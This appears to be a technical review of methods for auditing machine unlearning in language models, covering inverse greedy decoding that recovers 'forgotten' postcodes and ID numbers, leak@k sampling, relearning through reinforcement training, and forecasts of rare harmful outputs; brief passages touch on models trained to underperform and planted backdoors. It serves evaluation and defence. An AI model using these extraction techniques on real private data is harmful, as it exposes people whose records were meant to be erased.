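Here C_t is the list of admissible tokens at step t, q is the question with the start of the answer, and v_{<t} is the sequence of tokens already chosen. After each choice, the search appends the token to the text and repeats the step. Blood types are short enough that the auditor can compute the probability of all eight and pick the least likely one.

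Hu and colleagues matched the search to the training objective. They used inverse greedy decoding for GA, GD and GA+KL because all three raise the loss on the right answer. They used restricted greedy decoding for PO because PO only trains the model to produce a refusal. The supplied start of the answer takes the model past the point where a refusal would begin, and the short list excludes refusal words.

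In the five-token example, inverse greedy decoding returns token A after nine steps of gradient ascent. After five steps of IDK training, restricted greedy decoding returns A because its list excludes the refusal token R.

NPO lowers the answer's probability less strongly as the answer becomes less likely, so the answer doesn't necessarily end up at either extreme of the token ranking. For NPO, Hu and colleagues tried restricted greedy decoding, then restricted beam search, which keeps the N most likely partial answers at each step instead of one. Studies of model editing call N the candidate budget. Hu and colleagues scored the best of the final N candidates against the true answer. This measures whether some trace of the answer remains, but someone who didn't know the answer would have to work out which candidate was right.

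### What the audit recovered

Under ordinary decoding, the models unlearned with GA, GD and GA+KL often had errors above 0.8, and many of their outputs were strings of repeated digits. On postcodes, the GA+KL model had the maximum error of 1.00, yet inverse greedy decoding recovered about 97% of what it had supposedly forgotten. This is presumably the share of correct characters, since 116 out of 120 is about 97%, while five people and four questions make only 20 postcodes, so the share of fully correct postcodes could only be a multiple of 5%.

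One invented person's postcode was N5J2E7. When asked for it directly, the GA+KL model produced a run of sixes, sevens and eights. Restricted greedy decoding gave J7B1B1, while inverse greedy decoding gave the correct postcode. On the GA model, inverse greedy decoding gave G5J2E7, recovering the other five characters even after getting the first one wrong.

The errors for birth years and SINs show how much the results vary with the method:

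| Method | Year, ordinary decoding | Year, inverse greedy | SIN, ordinary decoding | SIN, inverse greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| GD | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| GA+KL | 0.85 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Part of the improvement on birth years comes from the format alone. Guessing a random year between 1975 and 2005 gives an average error of 0.49, so GD's 0.44 is weak evidence that the model still holds the answers. GA+KL's 0.07 corresponds to an average miss of less than a year and a half, which guessing can't explain. The SIN results are also far better than guessing for all three gradient-ascent methods.

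For PO, restricted greedy decoding reduced the error on every attribute in both models:

| Attribute | DeepSeek-7B, ordinary decoding | DeepSeek-7B, restricted greedy | Qwen3-8B, ordinary decoding | Qwen3-8B, restricted greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIN | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

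DeepSeek-7B's ordinary errors on postcodes and SINs were already well below those of a random guess, so PO had not properly hidden these answers. It had hidden the birth years and blood types, but those answers were still at or near the top of the short list.

NPO resisted recovery better. Restricted greedy decoding hardly changed its errors, and inverse greedy decoding made its error on birth years much worse. In the main experiment, NPO's error on birth years was 0.55, about what a model that had never seen the records would get by guessing a year in the right range, although Hu and colleagues regard it as a sign of incomplete forgetting.

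With 10 or more beam search candidates, the best postcode from the NPO model was always closer to the truth than the best of the same number of random postcodes, and the result for SINs was similar. The comparison would be more convincing with the retrained model as the baseline, because beam search doesn't spread its candidates the way random sampling does.

The retrained control was a DeepSeek-7B model fine-tuned on everything except the forget set. Inverse decoding did not change its errors on postcodes and SINs, slightly lowered its error on blood types and slightly raised its error on birth years. After inverse decoding, the models unlearned with GA, GD and GA+KL had lower errors than the control on all four attributes.

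More unlearning made the answers easier to recover. As GD training went on, the error under ordinary decoding rose steadily while the error under inverse greedy decoding fell. A developer who measured only the error under ordinary decoding would have kept training and pushed the correct answers closer to the last rank.

Inverse decoding failed in some settings. It recovered nothing after unlearning with GA+KL at a high learning rate, but the model's accuracy on the records it was supposed to keep also fell almost to zero. On postcodes and SINs, GD, GA+KL and NPO all resisted recovery at the highest learning rates, again with heavy damage to the records to be kept.

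Rounding the weights to 4 bits restored much of an NPO-unlearned model's knowledge of the Harry Potter books, but by itself it recovered almost nothing here. It also made inverse decoding much less effective on SINs, raising the error from 0.16 to 0.82 for GD and from 0.11 to 0.80 for GA+KL. Rounding to 8 bits barely changed the SIN results. The order of very unlikely tokens evidently depends on finer detail in the weights than 4-bit rounding preserves.

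### Why last place identifies an answer

If a model was never trained on a person's postcode, the way it ranks possible characters will be unrelated to which ones are correct. The correct letter will rank last of the 26 about one time in 26, and the correct digit will rank last of the ten about one time in ten. If the correct character ranks last far more often than that, the model must still contain information about the postcode, and a character's unusually low rank is evidence that it is the correct one.

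The number of possible postcodes is

$$26^3 \times 10^3 = 17{,}576{,}000 \approx 2^{24.1}$$

so identifying one takes about 24 bits of information. Each letter accounts for 4.7 bits and each digit for 3.3. If the right character is last at all six positions, an auditor who always picks the last one gets all 24 bits. An ignorant model would produce that pattern by chance once in 17.6 million postcodes, exactly as often as it would put the right character first at all six positions. The auditor doesn't need to score every postcode either, since the six short lists contain only 108 tokens between them.

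Knowing the format of a postcode lets an auditor use these low ranks to find the answer. Suppose the right letter ranks 90,000th in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Another 10,000 tokens rank lower, most of them word fragments and symbols that could never appear in a postcode, so the letter's position in the full ranking doesn't identify it. If the auditor keeps only the 26 letters, the right one may well rank last.

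The standard measure of memorised secrets doesn't detect this. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced exposure, which ranks a secret among all n strings of the same format, from most to least likely:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 n - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

A postcode in first place has an exposure of 24.1 bits. A secret that the model hasn't memorised ranks in the middle on average, where its exposure is about 1 bit (Jagielski, 2023, *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*). A postcode in last place has an exposure of 0, so by this measure it is slightly safer than one the model has never seen, even though its position identifies it completely.

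Researchers still use exposure to look for weak memorisation. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) ranks planted four-digit codes among all 10,000 possibilities. It warns that exposure doesn't measure the probability of recovery, because a code can rank first among the candidates even when greedy decoding would produce something else. Restricted greedy decoding exploits this gap for PO.

Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who conceal what they know. In a forced-choice test, the examinee answers a series of two-option questions and must guess if they don't know. Someone who knows nothing will get about half right. On 20 questions, a guesser has a 2% chance of getting five or fewer right, so a score that low suggests the person recognises the right answers and is avoiding them.

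Ashkenazi, Goldzweig and colleagues (2024), in *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment*, gave the test to 277 students who had to deny attending their own college. In seven earlier studies they cite, the test caught between 27% and 59% of liars at a threshold that clears 95% of truthful people.

The test misses many liars because a substantial share of them deliberately answer at random (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019, *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*). An inverse search would also miss the right answer if an unlearning method left it near the middle of the ranking.

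The test for people needs many questions because each answer shows the examiner only which option the person chose. An auditor who can see a model's scores for all the options can sometimes recover a fact from a single question. When a model picks a wrong option out of four, the choice rules out only that option, but if the auditor knows that unlearning lowers the right option's score, the option with the lowest score is probably the answer.

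According to Lee and colleagues, over-unlearning reveals that a model once trained on the forgotten data. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) calls this a "Streisand effect". *FaLW* (2026) found the same abnormally low probabilities in classifiers unlearned with SalUn, a method that also trains on data to be kept. Hu and colleagues' audit goes further by recovering the content of the forgotten records.

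### Limits of the audit

The published scores are averages, so they don't show how many people's records the search recovered in full. An error of 0.33 on SINs means that about three of the nine digits were wrong on average. A third of the numbers could have been completely wrong and the rest correct, or every number could have had three wrong digits. A partial number is not much use to a thief, although it leaves fewer possibilities to try.

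Five people are also too few to estimate how often recovery would succeed on a larger set, but they are enough to rule out luck. Guessing even one complete postcode or SIN by chance would be very unlikely.

The models learned the records in an artificial way, by training on the same templated sentences for 30 epochs, and the audit then used that template as the start of the answer. Facts that a model has learned from scattered web pages may not be stored so neatly, and an auditor may not know what wording brings them out. The auditor might also have only a rough idea of their format. Even in this test, some of the published examples contain birth years such as 2085, which the stated rules exclude, so the restriction on years was apparently looser than described.

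Inverse greedy decoding needs the scores of low-probability tokens, which ordinary text output and short top-k lists don't show. Hu and colleagues designed it for auditors who have the model's weights and know how the developer unlearned the data. An auditor who didn't know the unlearning method could run both greedy and inverse greedy decoding, but would then have to choose between two candidate answers.

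### Multiple-choice and free-form knowledge

Most knowledge doesn't come with a short list of possible answers. Many phrases could follow "The author's father worked as a", and several could be correct. Without a list of candidates, inverse decoding would return the least likely of the 100,000 or so tokens, which would usually be meaningless. The method can therefore work only where an auditor can supply plausible candidates, as a multiple-choice question does.

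Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, apply the principle to such questions. They argue that a forgotten answer should not consistently rank first or last among the options, because consistently ranking last is only "reversible anti-knowledge". They test for this with a least-likely rule, which always picks the option with the lowest score.

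The test questions concern invented people whose faces a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had learned to recognise. On 120 questions about people to be forgotten, the original model ranked the right option first 77 times and last only once. After unlearning with FASD, the paper's own method, the model ranked the right option first 19 times, second 36, third 36 and last 29. A model with no information about the answers would rank it in each place about 30 times, so choosing the least likely option, which was right 24% of the time, did no better than chance.

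The correct answer ranked first only nineteen times, and random guessing would do that badly only about once in a hundred tries. However, ruling out the model's top choice and guessing among the other three was right only 28% of the time. When Chen and colleagues rotated the options through all four positions, the model's accuracy was also 28%, which suggests that much of the shortfall came from the order of the options. FASD applies NPO's fading penalty to the words that contain the fact and trains the refusal separately, which may be why the correct answers didn't cluster at the bottom of the ranking.

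Two controls tested refusal without unlearning. In the first, the original model was instructed to reply "I don't know", and it refused every question. When it had to choose a letter under the same instruction, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 64% without the instruction. In the second, adding a refusal direction to the model's last layer produced a 93% refusal rate, but the model was still right 46% of the time when it had to choose. These controls agree with the PO results on personal records in showing that a refusal can leave the right answer well ahead of the alternatives.

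An auditor can look for forgotten answers without assuming in advance that they rank at the top or the bottom. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) trains a linear classifier on an unlearned model's logits for half of a set of four-choice questions, then uses it to predict the right options for the other half. Such a classifier could pick up a pattern such as the right option tending to score lowest. After successful unlearning, its accuracy should be no better than 25%.

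Multiple-choice results depend on what the auditor scores, though. The auditor can compare either the scores of the letters A to D or the average logprobs of the answer texts. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning brought an unlearned model back to the base model's accuracy when letters were compared, but not when answer texts were. If the correct letter ranks last, this may therefore only show that training lowered that letter's score, and it is weaker evidence of whether the model retains the fact.

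Inverse decoding, which picks the least likely answer, can also fail when unlearning makes the right answer more likely. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) used gradient ascent to make a model forget how to solve certain problems. In one version, the average logprob of the solution's tokens fell by 0.14, while that of the final answer's tokens rose by 0.98. The model got more problems wrong, even though the right final answer had become more likely after the written solution.

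Evidence also suggests that some methods leave less to find. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a readout meant to detect answers that a model holds but doesn't give. It worked on models that had been prompted to conceal their knowledge or trained to underperform. After unlearning with RMU or NPO, the readout fell to the same level as for facts the model never knew. That fits NPO's resistance to both greedy searches, though according to the paper, light fine-tuning can bring back some of the knowledge.

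### The top-k exclusion rate

Some researchers already measure ranks, but only at the top. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, use the top-k exclusion rate, the share of forgotten tokens that are not among the model's k most likely predictions:

$$\text{TR}_k = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{rank}(t) > k\right]$$

T is the set of forgotten tokens, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The measure detects answers that have dropped only from first to second or third place. It is also relevant to sampling, which *Leak@k* (2025) uses to look for answers that greedy decoding doesn't produce.

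On TOFU with k = 5, gradient ascent scored 0.98 and NPO 0.97. ULD, which subtracts a second model's logits during decoding, scored 0.47, so about half of the forgotten tokens were still among the top five. Tan and colleagues' own method, attention shifting, reduces the model's attention to the words that carry the facts. It scored 0.97 with k = 5. With k = 50 it scored between 0.92 and 0.94, even when they reworded the questions or added noise to them. They take this as a sign that the method suppresses the underlying memory and doesn't merely mask it.

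The rate can't support that conclusion, because it treats every rank below k alike, so a token in 51st place counts as excluded just as a token in last place does. Gradient ascent scores highest in this comparison, but it belongs to the family of methods for which Hu and colleagues read forgotten answers from the bottom of the list. If the ranking included only the ten digits, a model with no information about the right digit would leave it out of the top five about half the time. A model that always ranked the right digit last would score a perfect 1.0, even though inverse greedy decoding would recover the digit every time.

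Ranking the methods by similarity to a retrained model nearly reverses the order. ULD scored 0.89, NPO 0.58, gradient ascent 0.23 and attention shifting 0.17. Tan and colleagues argue that similarity is the wrong goal when a refusal is better than a made-up answer, which is reasonable for a model's replies to users. They also acknowledge that their method suppresses behaviour and may leave traces inside the model. Reporting the full distribution of ranks next to a retrained model's would better show whether the scores still contain the answer. Chen and colleagues report such a distribution for four options, compared with chance.

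Even a perfect match would not prove that the information is gone. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove that for any model, one can build another that gives identical outputs on every input but still contains all the features of the original model in a hidden layer. Those features are connected to the output with weights of zero, so they don't affect any score. In their experiments on image classifiers, editing one layer made a planted backdoor look weak at the output, but the backdoor returned after one to ten further training steps. A rank audit can show that an answer is still present, but if it finds nothing, the answer may still be stored in a hidden layer without affecting the output scores.

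## How often suppressed answers return under repeated sampling

A rank audit requires the model's scores. Someone who sees only text has to wait until the decoder happens to draw the suppressed answer, but can ask the same question many times. If each reply contains the answer with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of seeing it at least once in n replies is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

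| Probability per reply | At least once in 16 | At least once in 128 | At least once in 1,000 | Replies needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 72% | Over 99.9% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 12% | 63% | 693 |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 9.5% | About 6,900 |

These figures apply when the decoder samples from the whole distribution. A test that uses greedy decoding can't distinguish a probability of 0.01 from zero.

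### Leak@k and its estimator

*Leak@k* turns this arithmetic into a score for unlearning. Each reply gets a score S between 0 and 1 for how fully it gives away the forgotten answer, and leak@k is the expected highest score among k replies:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

If the score is simply 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, this is the probability of at least one leak in k replies. An auditor could estimate it by drawing k replies and checking for a leak, but the result would depend heavily on luck. A steadier method is to draw a larger number n, count the c replies that leak, and average over every possible set of k replies among them:

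$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of those sets that contain no leak. If 2 of 200 replies leak and k is 64, a set of 64 misses both leaks with probability (136/200) × (135/199), or 0.46, so leak@64 is about 0.54. Putting the observed rate of 0.01 into the earlier formula would give 0.47. Estimates made that way are too low on average, whereas the formula above is unbiased. For graded scores, the estimate is the average of this calculation over all thresholds between 0 and 1.

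### Results on three test sets

*Leak@k* sampled 200 replies to each question in TOFU, MUSE-News and WMDP. For TOFU, the task was to make Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct forget 20 authors, who were covered by 400 questions. A classifier judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. Word overlap would have been a misleading measure, since a reply that gave the wrong genre for an author still scored 0.8 on ROUGE.

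The table shows TOFU results at temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off. BLUR-NPO treats forgetting and retention as two nested optimisation problems, and LoUK aims to adjust relatively few parameters. RULE-GradDiff is the paper's own method, built on gradient difference.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
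| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Sampling only one reply per question can rank unlearning methods wrongly. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO in one reply but more often over 128. Leaks are also spread unevenly across questions. If every question had NPO's average leak probability of 0.206 per reply, practically all of them would leak within 128 replies, but about a quarter did not.

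Average scores hide most of this. In a separate comparison, after unlearning with NPO, answers leaked on 19.0% of questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of sampled replies. These averages are close because two opposite shifts nearly cancelled out. Questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of sampled replies, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%.

Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. On TOFU, leakage stayed almost flat as k grew when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1, but rose with k when top-p was 1, even at temperature 0.2. This is probably because the top token usually has more than 0.2 of the probability, so a top-p of 0.2 removes every other token and is equivalent to greedy decoding.

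A low temperature keeps every token possible but makes unlikely ones much rarer. A temperature of 0.2 raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the fifth power. A token half as likely as the leader becomes 32 times less likely than the leader. If those are the only two candidates, it still has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 128 draws. A token one-tenth as likely as the leader becomes 100,000 times less likely and will probably never appear. Leaks at low temperature therefore suggest that the leaked answers were not far less likely than the top choice.

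On MUSE-News, where the score was the share of the reference answer's words that a reply contained, NPO's score rose from 0.23 with one draw to 0.94 with 128. The original model's rose from 0.38 to 0.97. In one example, drawing a single unlikely token made the rest of the answer likely. The forgotten fact was the price of a driving test, £45.50. After the pound sign, the unlearned model gave the digit 4 a probability of 0.18. After the 4, it gave the 5 a probability of 0.64, and the final digits about 0.86. These probabilities are averages over only two leaking replies, but they fit the evidence that suppression acts mainly on the first token of a fact.

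The WMDP results are harder to interpret. RMU's accuracy on the biology questions rose with repeated sampling, but a model choosing at random among four options would pick the right one at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. When the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, NPO chose it 94% of the time and RMU 63%. Free-text answers are better evidence. When a second language model graded them, RMU leaked more as the number of samples grew at temperature 1 and top-p 1, but hardly at all when both were 0.2. NPO leaked nothing because it wrote gibberish.

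### Why the retrained model also leaks

The retrained model's leak@128 of 0.622 on TOFU is a baseline for interpreting the other scores. This model was not trained on the forgotten authors, so its answers about them are guesses, and 128 guesses often include the right one when the question is about a genre or a parent's occupation. The classifier's mistakes also accumulate across samples. If it wrongly counted 1% of replies as leaks, 72% of questions would show an apparent leak within 128 replies.

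A score that rises with k is therefore weak evidence of retained knowledge. The relevant measure is how far a model's score exceeds the retrained model's. At k = 128, this excess is 0.264 for the original model and 0.123 for NPO, so by this measure NPO removed roughly half of what training had added. BLUR-NPO's average score of 0.552 is below the retrained model's, but some individual facts could still have survived.

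Sampling also raised the retrained model's average apparent leakage from 8.3% under greedy decoding to 16.8%, while NPO's barely changed. These comparisons do not fully support the claim in *Leak@k* that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting.

A correct answer is stronger evidence of remaining knowledge on some questions than on others. One MUSE question asks which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model produced the answer, 669, within 64 replies. One TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date. At temperature 0.2, none of the retrained model's 128 replies gave the right name, Moshe Ben-David, but the NPO model did. A full name is hard to guess, so this is much better evidence that NPO had not removed the fact than a correct answer to the bus question would be.

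### RULE

A fixed forget set penalises particular sentences, so a model can still express the same fact in other words. The paper's remedy, Robust Unlearning under Leak@k (RULE), finds those other wordings by sampling from the model during training. It is unrelated to the reinforcement-learning method of the same name.

On TOFU, the process begins with a round of ordinary unlearning. The current model then writes 20 replies to each question about the forgotten authors and five to each question about other authors. The classifier selects the replies that imply the correct answer. Those about forgotten authors are added to the forget set, and those about other authors to the data to be kept. The model trains on the enlarged sets for five epochs, and the cycle runs three times. The whole procedure takes about two hours.

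RULE-GradDiff reached a leak@128 of 0.041 without losing performance on the retained authors, scoring 0.397 against the original model's 0.369. The gain was smaller on MUSE-News, where RULE with NPO still scored 0.68 at k = 128, down from 0.79 for BLUR-NPO, the model it started from.

But on TOFU, RULE-GradDiff leaks 15 times less often than a model never trained on the authors. The training loop makes this likely because it penalises every correct reply, including lucky guesses. If the untrained model would name "leadership" as an author's subject one time in ten, RULE trains its model never to name it. An auditor who noticed that one plausible subject was always missing could identify the answer by elimination, much as inverse greedy decoding does from token scores.

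A low score could also have a harmless explanation. If the model declines to answer, or replies too vaguely to imply any particular fact, the absence of the right answer reveals little. Leak@k alone can't distinguish this from a model that avoids the right answer. Comparing the wrong answers with those of a retrained model would help, since avoidance should leave a gap in an otherwise normal range of guesses.

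### Bounds on the chance of a leak

Two leaks in 200 replies give an estimated rate of 1%, but the true rate could be higher. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, calculate an upper limit that holds with a chosen level of confidence. For S leaks in n replies, the limit is the Clopper–Pearson bound:

$$M_{\text{bin}} = B(1-\alpha;\; S+1,\; n-S)$$

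B is a quantile of the beta distribution, and α is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. At 95% confidence, 2 leaks in 200 replies are compatible with a leak rate of up to 3.1%. At that rate, leak@64 would be 0.87 instead of the estimated 0.54. Estimates for a single question are therefore imprecise, but averages over a whole test set are stable. When *Leak@k* repeated its TOFU evaluation of one model 25 times, the standard deviation of leak@128 was 0.007.

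With no leaks, the bound simplifies to 1 − α^(1/n). Even after 1,024 replies without a leak, the true leak rate could be as high as 0.29%. At that rate, another 1,000 replies would contain at least one leak about 95% of the time. A more general bound for graded scores requires no assumption about their distribution, but it is looser and can't go below 3.8% with 1,024 replies.

Scholten and colleagues applied the binary bound to a version of Llama-2 that had unlearned Harry Potter. The unlearning appeared successful under greedy decoding, but the upper limit on leakage exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. Some of the true rates may be lower than these limits, and a reply containing a keyword counts as a leak even if the model guessed it. The researchers also sampled 1,024 replies from three chat models to harmful requests. For all three, average toxicity was higher than greedy decoding had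 indicated, so tests of refusal training that rely on greedy decoding can also miss harmful replies.

They make the model's replies to forget-set questions less varied by adding a term to the NPO loss that reduces entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. A small opposing term applies to data the model should keep. During generation, the system also switches to greedy decoding whenever the model is confident enough. In their tests, this nearly eliminated variation in replies about the forgotten authors without reducing diversity elsewhere.

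The entropy term did not help in *Leak@k*. NPO had a leak@128 of 0.764 with it and 0.745 without it. The two studies used different models and settings, and the later one tested the loss term but apparently not the switch to greedy decoding. Reducing the variety of outputs also makes leaks rarer in samples without making the model resemble a retrained one, which would spread its probability over many answers.

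### Calculating the probability directly

An auditor with access to log-probabilities can calculate the probability of a known answer without sampling. They feed the model the question and the answer together, then add the logprobs of the answer tokens. If each token in a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.25, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million. The calculation takes one pass through the model, whereas sampling would take about 730,000 replies for an even chance of seeing the answer.

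Liu and colleagues use this approach to measure how hard it is to extract training text. They say a model satisfies (l, b)-inextractability if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to obtain any protected passage of l tokens. For the most exposed passage, with a probability p per query,

$$b = -\log_2 p$$

A passage that greedy decoding produces every time has b = 0. Each additional unit of b doubles the expected number of queries.

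The probability depends on decoding settings, which many interfaces let users change, so the researchers look for the worst case. A token of rank r can never be more likely than any of the r − 1 tokens above it. Whatever the temperature or truncation, its probability is therefore at most 1/r, and the probability of a passage is at most the product of these limits:

$$p \le \prod_{t=1}^{l} \frac{1}{r_t}$$

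In the five-token example, suppressed token A has a probability of 0.0016 at temperature 1. Because it ranks fifth, changing the sampling settings can raise its probability to at most 0.2, and keeping five tokens at a high enough temperature would bring it close to that limit. No real attacker could tune the settings this way at every position, because they would need to know the rank of each correct token. The limit shows how much a test with a single choice of settings might underestimate the chance of sampling a suppressed token.

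Fixed sampling settings can miss much of the text a model is able to produce. An earlier extraction measure keeps only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so any passage containing a token ranked below 40th has a probability of zero. When Liu and colleagues applied this measure to web text in Llama-3.1-8B's training data, the share of passages counted as extractable levelled off at about 1.5%, even with 100,000 attempts per passage. The lowest-ranked correct token in their sample ranked 126,122nd.

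Further training that combined instruction tuning with a method that discourages verbatim copying reduced the share of book passages extractable within 2^32 expected queries from 20% to 0.4%. Limiting what the API returned reduced it further, to 0.03%.

Direct calculation gives the probability of only one exact string. "Her books are about leadership" and "She mainly writes on leadership" reveal the same fact, but each has its own probability, and there are too many variants to add up. Unlearning makes this problem worse because it may lower the probability of the sentence in the forget set but not of its paraphrases. A low logprob for the reference answer is therefore poor evidence that the fact is gone. Liu and colleagues found that close variants of a passage tend to become more or less likely together, which helps with small edits but not with a complete rewording.

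An auditor using log probabilities can reduce the problem of multiple wordings by supplying the start of a sentence and scoring only the word that carries the fact, but must still know the fact. Sampling needs no reference wording and counts all paraphrases at once, provided that a person or program can recognise a correct answer. Log probabilities suit exact text, such as a postcode or a copied passage, while sampling suits knowledge that a model can express in many ways.

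### From occasional leaks to reliable ones

An occasional correct reply is also useful to someone who can train the model further. LUNAR is an unlearning method that changes a single weight matrix so that questions about forgotten material produce internal states associated with "I don't know". In an audit of LUNAR that used Llama-2-7B and fictional legal contracts, the model after unlearning answered about 5% of the questions correctly on one try, and about 30% at least once in sixteen tries.

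The auditor then trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of replies to each question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score depended on word overlap with the true answer. GRPO needs some correct replies to begin with, because if every reply in a group fails, they all get the same score and there is nothing to reinforce. After five epochs, the model answered 60% of the questions correctly on the first try.

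Most of the weight changes were in layers before the one LUNAR had edited, so training had bypassed the edit instead of reversing it. The final 60% is twice the share of questions that had produced a correct reply in sixteen tries. Training may have produced rare correct replies to more questions, or learning to answer some questions may have weakened the suppression of answers to others.

Third, the model may have learned some of the answers from the reward, since the scorer had access to them. Running the same training on a model that had never seen the contracts would show how large this effect is. Another part of the audit avoided the problem by changing the model's activations instead of its weights. Comparing the internal states for refused and answered questions revealed which layer had been edited. Partly undoing the shift there restored 45% of the answers without further training,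 which is strong evidence that much of the information had survived.

### Rare harmful outputs at deployment scale

A deployed model answers many different questions, most of them once or a few times. If question i has a probability p_i of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one such output in n questions is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

If a model has a one in 100,000 chance of giving a suppressed answer to each question, the chance that it gives at least one across 500,000 independent questions is over 99%. A test with 1,000 questions would probably find none.

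Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a small test. They measure each question's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is informative even when no sampled reply shows that behaviour. They then examine how the highest probability in a batch of questions grows with the size of the batch.

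Their forecast transforms each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory suggests that, among the riskiest questions, this score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Equivalently, the highest probability Q(n) expected among n questions follows

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-c}$$

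where C and c come from the fit. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. Two more factors of 5/6 give about 3.5, so the forecast for 100,000 questions is roughly 10⁻³·⁵, or 1 in 3,000.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used log-probabilities to calculate how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. From tests of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest probability they would find among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude) for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the test questions.

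Individual errors varied widely around the average, with 72% of the forecasts falling within a factor of ten. The new method's forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. When 1,000 test questions were used to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all questions, the new method missed by 1.3 orders of magnitude and the log-normal method by 2.5.

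These results mostly concern one fixed sentence per substance, so they don't count other ways of giving the same information. For a more realistic measure, the researchers drew at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 questions and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts were still close, with an average error of 0.17 in the highest probability, and were right about whether that probability would pass 0.5 in 75% of cases. This measure takes much more computation because it needs up to 500 replies per question.

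The forecasts also rely on users asking the same kinds of questions as the testers. Jones and colleagues did not test the effect of a changing mix of questions, and attackers change their questions when earlier ones fail. A forecast can therefore be used to estimate how risk grows with ordinary use of a known kind, but it is much less reliable when someone is searching for weaknesses.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

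Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a simpler problem with exactly defined inputs. They feed random strings of tokens to small models with one, two or four layers and estimate how often a given token ranks first. Decoding is greedy, so all the randomness comes from the input. The chosen tokens rank first at rates between one in 100,000 inputs and one in a billion. They establish the true rates with 2^32 runs (about 4.3 billion), then allow each estimation method only 65,536.

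Two of their methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that favour the target token, sample those more often and correct for the bias:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

Here M(x) is the model's top token for input x, t is the target token, p is the original distribution of inputs and q is the altered one. If an input is 10,000 times as common under q as under p, each occurrence has a weight of 1/10,000. One method adjusts each position in the input separately, while the other also accounts for combinations of tokens.

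The other two methods record the model's final activations or logits on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from them, so they don't need to find an input that triggers the target. The better one splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them across samples, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. The two importance-sampling methods did best, and of those two, the one that accounts for combinations of tokens did better on larger models. The recombination method came next. The remaining method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one, was barely better than giving the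 same answer for every token.

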